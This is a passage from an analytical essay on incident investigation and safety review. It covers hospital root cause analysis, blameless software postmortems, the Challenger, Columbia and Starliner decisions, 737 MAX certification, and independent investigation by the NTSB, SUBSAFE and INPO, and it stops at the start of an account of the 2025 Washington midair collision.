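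Every item in that plan depended on people taking more care. Peerally and colleagues argue that this is typical and trace it to how hospitals investigate. The investigators are usually local staff with little training in accident analysis, working to a deadline of 45 days in the United States or 60 in Britain. They must also keep working with the colleagues they interview. They may therefore stop at a cause that suits everyone and leave out any that the hospital would find awkward or could not fix. Some causes lie with suppliers of drugs or equipment, over whom a single hospital has little power. In *Root-cause analysis*, an editorial on the New York study, Trbovich and Shojania add that hospitals often lack the authority to make the more effective changes.

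If that diagnosis is right, telling investigators to write stronger recommendations will have a limited effect. More expertise might help. *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*, by Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, describes a group of seven hospitals in Virginia that used human factors, the study of how well equipment and tasks suit people, to try to design stronger and longer-lasting fixes. But a human factors specialist cannot redesign a manufacturer's packaging either. Peerally and colleagues want professional investigators and want hospitals to pool their incident reports, because a design fault that looks like one person's slip in a single hospital may be obvious in reports from fifty.

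Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), a reply to Peerally and colleagues, agrees with most of the pitfalls they list but maintains that root cause analysis is probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. A reader's letter in the trade journal PSQH, *Letter to the Editor*, objects that critics look only at health care, and that properly executed analyses have a well-documented record in other industries. The objection to relying on one sector is reasonable, but the condition "properly executed" makes the method hard to test, because a defender can always say that a failed analysis did not meet it. The National Patient Safety Foundation tried to address the method's weakness by proposing a new name, "root cause analysis and action".

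England went further in 2022, when its National Health Service (NHS) began replacing the Serious Incident Framework, under which every incident above a severity threshold led to a formal investigation, usually a root cause analysis. The new Patient Safety Incident Response Framework drops the threshold. Each NHS organisation plans which incidents to investigate, based on what it expects to learn, and may use other methods, such as reviewing many similar cases together. Hibbert and colleagues had similarly suggested that investigators in Victoria might learn more by combining existing reports than by investigating the same kind of event again. However, a hospital with more discretion can also avoid investigating an embarrassing incident by deciding that it would learn little from it.

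### Blameless postmortems in software

Software engineers had a different worry, that people would hide what they had done. John Allspaw, then in charge of technical operations at Etsy, set out the blameless postmortem in a 2012 post on the company's engineering blog. He argued that engineers who contribute to an outage should be able to describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed. Investigators should try to understand why the engineers' actions made sense to them at the time. Google's later guidance rests on the same argument.

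In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare postmortems. The group, SNAFUcatchers, named its report STELLA. Each company presented an incident that its engineers had contained. The others repeatedly said that they could see how it might happen, or that it had happened to them.

SNAFUcatchers argue that engineers see the running system only through screens and infer the rest from a mental model that is incomplete and quickly becomes outdated. A surprising failure therefore usually means somebody's model was wrong, and a postmortem is a chance to correct it. The workshop did not test this idea, and the companies chose their own cases, all of which were successes in some sense. The idea does explain why engineers might learn from a postmortem that leads to no fix.

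In a study published in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, 91% of survey respondents said the core purpose of a postmortem was to collect and record fixes. The study describes the usual meeting as an hour long, with participants brainstorming fixes towards the end, when somebody asks how to make sure this never happens again. The fixes then compete with new features for engineers' time. The most common type of postmortem template often serves mainly to record that the organisation "did something".

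The researcher also spent three months observing 12 engineers in three teams at a company chosen for its strong performance. The engineers decided on their fixes before the meeting and used the meeting to work out what each team had believed about the system. In one case, a security engineer had switched off some options in a networking library that the whole company used. Days later, another team released a new version of its service and caused an outage. The postmortem showed that the security team did not know which versions of its library were in use. The security team now tracks them and asks teams still on old versions why they haven't upgraded.

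That is a better response than reminding everyone to update, and it came from asking what each team knew. But the study covered only one company and did not compare its outages with those of other companies, so the company may simply have had good engineers.

### One outage, two analyses

Software engineers also disagree about the term "root cause". In the ACM Queue study, developers used it twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. A few companies include a reminder in their postmortem templates that root causes do not exist.

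An attempt to set up a single test server failed because the company's software repository held a version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, that was incompatible with a new application. Someone then changed the "recipe", the instructions that a tool called Chef uses to configure servers, to install the newest version. The change applied to every server by default. Chef, which checked for new instructions every ten minutes, began updating several hundred machines, and Apache then failed to start on them. The site slowed down as servers dropped out, and engineers lost some monitoring tools that depended on Apache. Restarting Apache worked, but full recovery took several hours. The site stayed up because the update process was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

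A common technique in root cause analysis is the "five whys", in which investigators ask why something happened, then ask why of each answer. In this incident, the site slowed down because Apache had stopped on many servers. Apache had stopped because the servers had received a version that would not start. They had received it because somebody had changed the recipe for all of them. That person made the change believing that setting up one server could not affect the others. An investigator can stop there and name the recipe change as the root cause. In a wider analysis, the investigator asks what allowed the failure to spread, what limited it and what slowed the repair. The table gives illustrative actions that each analysis might plausibly produce, not the company's own fixes.

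| | A single chain of causes | A wider analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | An engineer changed the recipe without limiting it to one server | A routine change could reach every server, and nothing stopped it when servers began to fail |
| Actions on the change | Correct the recipe, train engineers, and have a second person approve changes | Apply new recipes to one server by default, and halt an update when updated servers fail |
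| Actions on the recovery | None | Run the monitoring tools on something other than Apache |
| Actions on the lucky escape | Repair the update process on the servers that missed the new version | Keep some servers on the old version deliberately until the new one has proved itself |

The last row matters most. Repairing the broken update process would remove the only thing that kept the site running, even though the repair looks like sensible maintenance. Someone following the chain of causes might never notice this, because the surviving servers played no part in causing the outage.

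A defender of the method could fairly call this a caricature, since one more "why" would have led to the default setting, and changing that is a strong action. In *Root cause analysis in the NHS*, Kumar, Kline and Boylin cite a definition under which a root cause is any factor whose removal would have prevented the event, and a proper analysis should find all of them. By this test the outage had at least four: the incompatible version in the repository, the instruction to install the newest one, the default setting and the mistaken belief. Under this definition the method doesn't assume a single cause, but anyone who names one of the four as *the* root cause has chosen it, perhaps because it was the easiest to discuss.

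Defenders also argue that an organisation has to choose something to fix. The wider analysis produces more work, and separate monitoring would need money and maintenance for years. Critics of the term also have to choose, but they can wait until they understand the incident better and then choose on better grounds, such as how many other failures an action would prevent. A rule that halts a failing update would catch almost any bad release, whereas correcting the recipe prevents a repeat of only this one. Nobody has shown that companies using either approach have fewer outages.

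### Blame and accountability

Critics of blameless reviews object that they let people escape responsibility. A surgeon who ignores the sponge count or an engineer who bypasses a safeguard to save time could simply blame "the system". Peerally and colleagues partly agree. They note that investigators in other high-risk industries do not set out to assign blame, but that those industries still hold people responsible for blatant transgressions and neglect. Hospitals also cannot keep a promise of "no blame", because employers, professional regulators and courts continue to punish people, in ways that can seem arbitrary to staff and patients.

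The usual reply is a "just culture", in which an organisation tolerates honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate harm. Allspaw, who used the term in the title of his post, takes accountability literally. In his version, engineers owe their colleagues a full account of what they did, and they then help to prevent a repeat.

It is hard to decide which acts are reckless. Some hospitals use a decision tree to sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable. Peerally and colleagues object that this ignores the messy conditions in which people work. If every nurse on a ward skips a check because the scanner takes five minutes to start, a hospital using the tree may blame whichever nurse was on duty when a patient was harmed. Hindsight bias is likely to make the judgement harsher.

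A more practical solution is to have some people investigate incidents and others handle discipline. Peerally and colleagues want investigators to concentrate on learning, and want clear rules, known in advance, for when they must refer a case to a regulator or the courts. If the same people do both jobs, an investigation can turn into a disciplinary hearing. Small software companies will find it harder to separate the two, because the manager who reads the postmortem often decides on promotions too.

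Blamelessness also doesn't settle who is responsible for the fixes. An engineer may deserve no blame for an outage, but a manager who agreed to repair the cause and then let the repair lapse for a year has much less excuse. The company in the ACM Queue study let its teams decline a fix altogether and accept a series of short outages if they had more important work. This can be sensible because the team knows the system best, but the team also saves itself work while customers put up with the outages. A company can still use the team's knowledge by having the team write down the risk it proposes to accept, and having someone who is responsible to customers for the service approve the decision and set a date to review it.

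## Design reviews in spaceflight and airliner development

In spaceflight and civil aviation, someone has to accept every known risk before a vehicle carries people. Reviewers cleared the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, Boeing's Starliner capsule and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Official investigators later examined all four decisions and recorded in detail what the reviewers knew, what they asked and why they approved each vehicle.

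### Challenger's seals

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint between two segments of the right booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas, with the second as a backup.

Engineers had doubted the joint since 1977. That year Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, filled a case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly where the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol did not think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply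 to either.

In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle by itself. The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, so officials waived that requirement about a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

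NASA recovered most of the boosters from the sea, so engineers could see how each flight had affected the rings. They could report their findings before the next launch at the flight readiness reviews, a series of meetings that began with the contractors and ended at NASA headquarters.

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 1.3 mm into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
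| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Reviewers accepted it, because analysis put the worst possible erosion at 2.3 mm and a ring with a 2.4 mm cut had sealed in a test |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas got past the first ring in several joints and heated a second ring | Marshall cut an 18-page briefing that named cold as a factor to a one-page chart that did not |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring lost 4.3 mm and never sealed | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

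The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the maximum that analysis had predicted. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, why anyone still trusted the same kind of analysis for the other joints. Mulloy answered that a low-pressure leak test had failed to reveal a bad seal in the nozzle joint, and that a test at higher pressure would reveal the problem in future.

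But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas came through the holes during flight. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol knew that the test could cause erosion, but they kept it because without it they could not be sure that the rings sealed.

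In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion and recommended continuing to fly while engineers worked urgently on a fix. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But senior managers never learned of the launch constraint, which NASA's rules required Marshall to report.

Closing the O-ring problem prematurely made this worse. In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems open for six months or more. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although its task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, that staff had marked the problem closed by mistake, and that this was why it did not come up at Challenger's readiness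 review. His explanation is incomplete, because the entry listing the problem as closed dates from 23 January, eight days after the headquarters readiness review, though a December entry had already recorded Thiokol's request.

### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. That evening they discussed the forecast with NASA's managers by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

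According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's managers objected strongly to Thiokol's advice. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, could not quantify the danger when asked.

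Thiokol had relevant data from a 1985 bench test, in which a compressed ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Mulloy had contrary evidence from two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, but those used a test device rather than a real joint.

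The flight records were stronger evidence than anyone on the call realised. The managers compared only the flights on which a joint between segments had been damaged, and among those flights temperature seemed to make no difference. They left out the undamaged flights. Engineers had examined boosters from 23 flights and found damage in these joints on seven, including all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is

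7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%, or about 1 in 250.

The stronger leak test could explain part of the pattern, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it on these joints. But even among only the 15 flights since then, six of which had damage, the chance is still about 1 in 90. These calculations benefit from hindsight, since somebody has to think of temperature before testing for it, but everyone was already talking about temperature that night.

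Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used photographs and a sketch to argue their case, but stopped when they saw that they were persuading no one. The four managers then decided to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

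Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. He said that on that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved it, because cold joints did not always fail. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that five of Challenger's six joints held the next morning.

Shortly before midnight, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. He warned Aldrich that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

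### Suppressed warnings or ordinary rules?

The Rogers Commission blamed Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself instead of reporting them to higher management, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. It also blamed the conditions in which they worked, finding that NASA had been cutting safety programmes while pressure for more flights grew (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

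Vaughan agreed that there was pressure but not that there was misconduct. In Vaughan's account, Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish their charts before fuelling began. Some drafted the final recommendation without seeing the data charts, and parts of the data contradicted the 53°F limit. NASA expected engineering arguments to be backed by numbers, so Marshall's managers, who had passed no-launch recommendations up to their superiors before, balked at passing on this one. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a manager asked whether anyone had more to add, and nobody spoke. People in Alabama and Florida did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that some of those people had been preparing to cancel the launch.

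Mulloy's defence fits Vaughan's explanation. He told the Commission that the cold broke no launch rule and that the question was for his own level to settle. But Marshall did break the rule about reporting launch constraints, which existed to prevent this kind of ignorance at headquarters.

The disagreement matters because the two diagnoses call for different remedies. If managers suppressed warnings, NASA needed to force information upwards. If everyone sincerely thought the damage acceptable, more reporting would only have repeated that judgement to headquarters. The August 1985 briefing supports Vaughan, because officials heard the history and let the shuttle fly, but the events of the night before the launch support the Commission. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit, and Marshall's director said he would have objected if he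 had known how many engineers were opposed. Both were speaking after seven people had died, however, when it would have been hard to say otherwise.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA redesigned the joint and changed how it made launch decisions. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, it lost Columbia in a similar way. During the launch in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the leading edge of a wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on the return to Earth, and the shuttle disintegrated, killing all seven people aboard.

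Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme. Vaughan explains that because the damage had been minor, NASA replaced the damaged tiles and treated the strikes as a maintenance problem. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster, and the next readiness review still cleared the following flight. The reviewers knew that shuttles had returned safely despite losing foam, but they did not ask how large a piece the wing could survive.

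While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked several times for close-up satellite photographs of the wing. The mission manager turned them down, in some cases because the request had not come through the proper channel. Photographs would also take time and could delay the next launch, and managers thought nothing could be done about any damage. The accident's investigators later had NASA study whether that was true. The study found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight.

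The investigators also noticed that engineers had again been left to show that the situation was unsafe. This time the demand was circular, because managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for photographs, and the engineers needed the photographs to get that evidence.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for experimental vehicles, the decision to fly depends on where the burden of proof lies. The vehicle stays on the ground if engineers must show that it is safe, but flies if they must show that it is dangerous. NASA's managers were right that an absolute standard of proof was impossible to meet, and the shuttle would never have flown under one. But Thiokol's engineers had asked only to stay within the range of temperatures in which the boosters had already flown. A review board can set such a limit in advance and require anyone who wants to exceed it to supply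 evidence that it is safe to do so.

### Engineers with authority of their own

After Columbia, the accident board recommended taking the power to grant waivers away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA gave formal technical authority to engineers outside the programmes' chain of command. Programme managers cannot overrule these engineers, and disputes go up both lines of management, if necessary to NASA's administrator. In 2003 NASA also set up the Engineering and Safety Center, which brings in specialists from across the agency to run their own tests and analyses of a programme's hardest problems. An engineer who is worried but lacks data, as Boisjoly did for colder temperatures, can now get help from specialists the programme does not fund.

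NASA's administrator can overrule officials who hold technical authority. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't show who was right. Griffin knew about his experts' objections when he accepted the risk, whereas the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger in 1986 did not know that engineers had objected.

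A readiness review delayed the launch of the space shuttle Discovery in February 2009. On the previous shuttle flight, a fragment had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank, and engineers feared that another fragment could rupture a pipe. After more than thirteen hours, the participants could not agree that the shuttle was safe, and managers postponed the launch without setting a new date. Over the next two weeks, several NASA centres tested what a loose fragment would do, and engineers adopted a better way to detect cracks in the valves. A second review approved the flight, and Discovery launched in March.

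The evidence in 2009 was about as inconclusive as it had been before Challenger, but this time doubt was enough to delay the launch. The reforms may have helped, but NASA had also lost a second shuttle since Challenger, and fear of losing a third would probably have made most managers cautious even without a reorganisation. Nobody knows whether the original valves would have failed.

### Starliner

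Boeing's Starliner was a test of the reforms on a vehicle that NASA bought rather than designed. Its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had two software errors and a loss of communication with the ground. NASA and Boeing formed a joint investigation team, which they called independent. It found both organisational and technical problems.

NASA eventually cleared Starliner to carry two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. As the capsule approached the station, several thrusters failed and the crew had trouble steering, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The crew regained control and docked. NASA spent the summer studying flight data and firing thrusters on the ground, and decided to bring the capsule back empty. The astronauts stayed on the station until March 2025 and returned in a capsule built by SpaceX.

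In February 2026 NASA published an investigation by a team it had chartered a year earlier. The team blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, mistakes by leaders and a breakdown in culture. NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the crew's loss of control near the station and the financial damage. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for two competing crew transport providers influence engineering decisions. According to Aerospace America, that wish at times overrode technical concerns.

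Other details resemble those of Challenger. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that the investigators described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant", and that Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had produced accumulated schedule pressure and decision fatigue. The investigators also found serious weaknesses in how NASA oversees its contractors, according to Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*.

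Starliner is therefore mixed evidence about the reforms. NASA had technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center throughout, but they did not keep the programme's goals out of engineering decisions. Yet in the most dangerous decision, NASA put safety ahead of those goals. It brought the capsule home without the astronauts, even though this embarrassed NASA and Boeing and set back the plan for two providers. NASA did not understand the failures when it had to choose, so Starliner's safe landing does not show that the decision was wrong. By February 2026 NASA still had not found the root cause.

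The investigation was also less independent than it might have been, because NASA itself chartered the team. The Space Review reports that Isaacman said the published version had cuts "only where legally required or as directed by our commercial partner". Many of the cuts are in the passages on the thrusters and helium leaks, so outside engineers cannot check the part of the analysis that matters most for the next flight.

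### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA cannot check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees often know the aircraft better than a regulator could, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

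The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some extreme manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The software now needed signals from only one kind of sensor, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted.

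A single faulty sensor could now push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated important certification documents when MCAS changed and had never presented it to the FAA as one complete function. Different groups at the agency each learned a little about it. The panel thought the FAA would probably have examined this novel use of the stabiliser more closely if it had been better informed. It also found signs that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had come under undue pressure.

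In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. The committee also reported that a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

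After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so the FAA might have approved the MAX even if it had delegated none of the work. Delegation had also been part of certifying earlier airliners with excellent safety records. The more specific failure was that Boeing built a different design from the one reviewers had assessed. A board can guard against this by requiring the project to reopen the safety assessment whenever a function gains more power or loses a safeguard, but only if someone tells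 the board about the change. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### The reviews that nobody investigates

Perrow's objection to accident reports, that they cover only the systems that failed, also applies to investigations of reviews. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two. If reviewers had knowingly accepted some anomaly before 90% of launches, and this had no effect on whether the shuttle came back, investigators would still have had an 81% chance of finding an accepted anomaly before both accidents. Learning whether accepting anomalies is dangerous would require comparing the lost flights with the others, the kind of comparison that Thiokol and NASA failed to make with the O-ring data.

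Vaughan read the records of the space shuttle boosters' reviews from 1981 onwards, not only those for Challenger's last flight. She found that the reviews rarely delayed a launch for a technical reason. This does not show whether they worked, because each level fixed the problems it found, so a review could improve a booster without moving the launch date. An early design review that persuades engineers to strengthen a part leaves even less evidence of its effect, since the project records the change as ordinary engineering and there is no accident to investigate.

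An agency could do better by studying a random sample of its past reviews. People who do not know how each project ended would record what the board saw, who objected and what changed as a result. NASA's archives would probably support such a study for the shuttle.

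## Independent investigation and inspection in aviation, submarines and nuclear power

NASA chartered the team that investigated Starliner, and NASA withheld parts of the report at Boeing's direction. American airlines have less control over investigations of their accidents, because a permanent federal agency conducts them with or without the airlines' consent. The US Navy and the nuclear power industry also set up permanent institutions after disasters. All three fields became much safer over the following decades, though much else changed at the same time.

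### Investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. The inquiry's only aim is to prevent further accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators may still punish people, but in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, unless an authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

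In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter accident sites, examine wreckage, copy records and subpoena witnesses. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board is small, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. An airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union might be parties to one investigation, and the law entitles the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to take part. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help collect facts and can propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the result.

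A manufacturer knows its aircraft better than anyone else, but it also expects lawsuits. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation study of the US National Transportation Safety Board published around 2000, warned that this conflict of interest could compromise investigations and recommended that the board make more use of independent experts.

The NTSB can't compel anyone to act on its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation may refuse them, but must respond within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board grades the response, publishes the grade and tracks the recommendation until it decides to close it. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure excludes open recommendations, including 60 on which the board considered the FAA's response unacceptable at the end of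 2025. It also doesn't measure whether the changes prevented accidents.

There is a case for not giving the board the power to impose rules. A regulator has to weigh the cost of a new rule, whereas the board can recommend what it thinks would be safest. If the board could impose rules, it would sometimes have to investigate accidents that its own rules had helped to cause.

### Confidential reports

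On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts can call them for details before removing their names from the reports. If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts alert whoever can deal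 with it. They also add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of an inadvertent violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. This gives people a selfish reason to report, which is probably more dependable than a sense of duty.

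The system has received about two million reports. Like other voluntary incident reports, they are better for discovering hazards than for measuring them. Airlines have since set up their own protected programmes and begun pooling the data. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official quoted in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), said companies would share information only if they trusted that it would not lead to enforcement action.

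### Certifying submarines

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater, that the reactor had then shut down, and that ice had blocked the compressed air meant to empty the ballast tanks. Some later analysts, working from underwater sound recordings, blame an electrical failure instead.

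The Navy had reason to doubt the pipes on the submarine Thresher, whether or not they caused it to sink. A shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. Thresher had around 3,000 such joints, so if the sample was representative, more than 400 were below standard. The yard did not test the rest before the submarine sailed.

In December 1963 the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the structures and systems that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. This narrow scope makes it practical to be very strict. For each structure or system, the builder must produce "objective quality evidence", a record of a measurement, test or observation that somebody else can verify. An experienced engineer's assurance is not enough. Without the evidence, the Navy does not certify the submarine for unrestricted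 operations. Later work on a certified part reopens its certification, so a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS would require a new review.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes how the Navy divides authority. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule but cannot approve a departure from the standard unless a separate technical authority agrees. A third group checks compliance. Its audit teams include people from other shipyards, and headquarters is audited too.

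The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Most of the 16 sank before the end of the Second World War, so the comparison is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it first appears. The Navy lost three between 1945 and the start of SUBSAFE. One had a battery explosion and fire, one collided with a ship, and the third, Thresher, was the only one clearly lost in the way SUBSAFE exists to prevent.

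Suppose that such losses would have continued at the rate of one every 18 years. The Navy should then have had three or four more by now, and the chance of having none through luck alone is

*e*^(−62/18) ≈ 3%.

This is some evidence that SUBSAFE helped. But the assumed rate comes from a single accident, and measuring a rate over a period that ends in a disaster tends to exaggerate it. Britain's Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began, so a navy can avoid such losses for decades without SUBSAFE.

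SUBSAFE also depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel, many of them for submarine hulls. The results looked like objective evidence to the Navy until a colleague noticed altered records. The metallurgist pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it did serious harm. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged that operators be sent new instructions. These had not reached Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, when a valve stuck open there in March 1979. The operators made the same mistake,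 and about half the core melted.

The American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. A presidential commission had urged them to set and enforce their own standards, and they knew that another accident at one plant could close all the others. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team, which includes people who work at other companies' plants, watches staff work and interviews them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

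INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public so that plants will be candid with its inspectors. But each plant's chief executive learns the plant's rating, and the other chief executives learn it at an annual meeting. The plants' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has linked its premiums to the ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can see the reports.

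Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the problems extended to senior management, and the company's top two executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO was effective partly because the plants feared the NRC.

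American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, their average output rose from under 60% of capacity to well over 80%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also ordered better instruments, control rooms and training, and had stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Operators also had a financial reason to avoid needless shutdowns, and adjusted equipment to prevent them. These figures measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a meltdown. In 2002, workers making repairs at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the lid was corroding.

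### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted path that ran close to the approach to runway 33.

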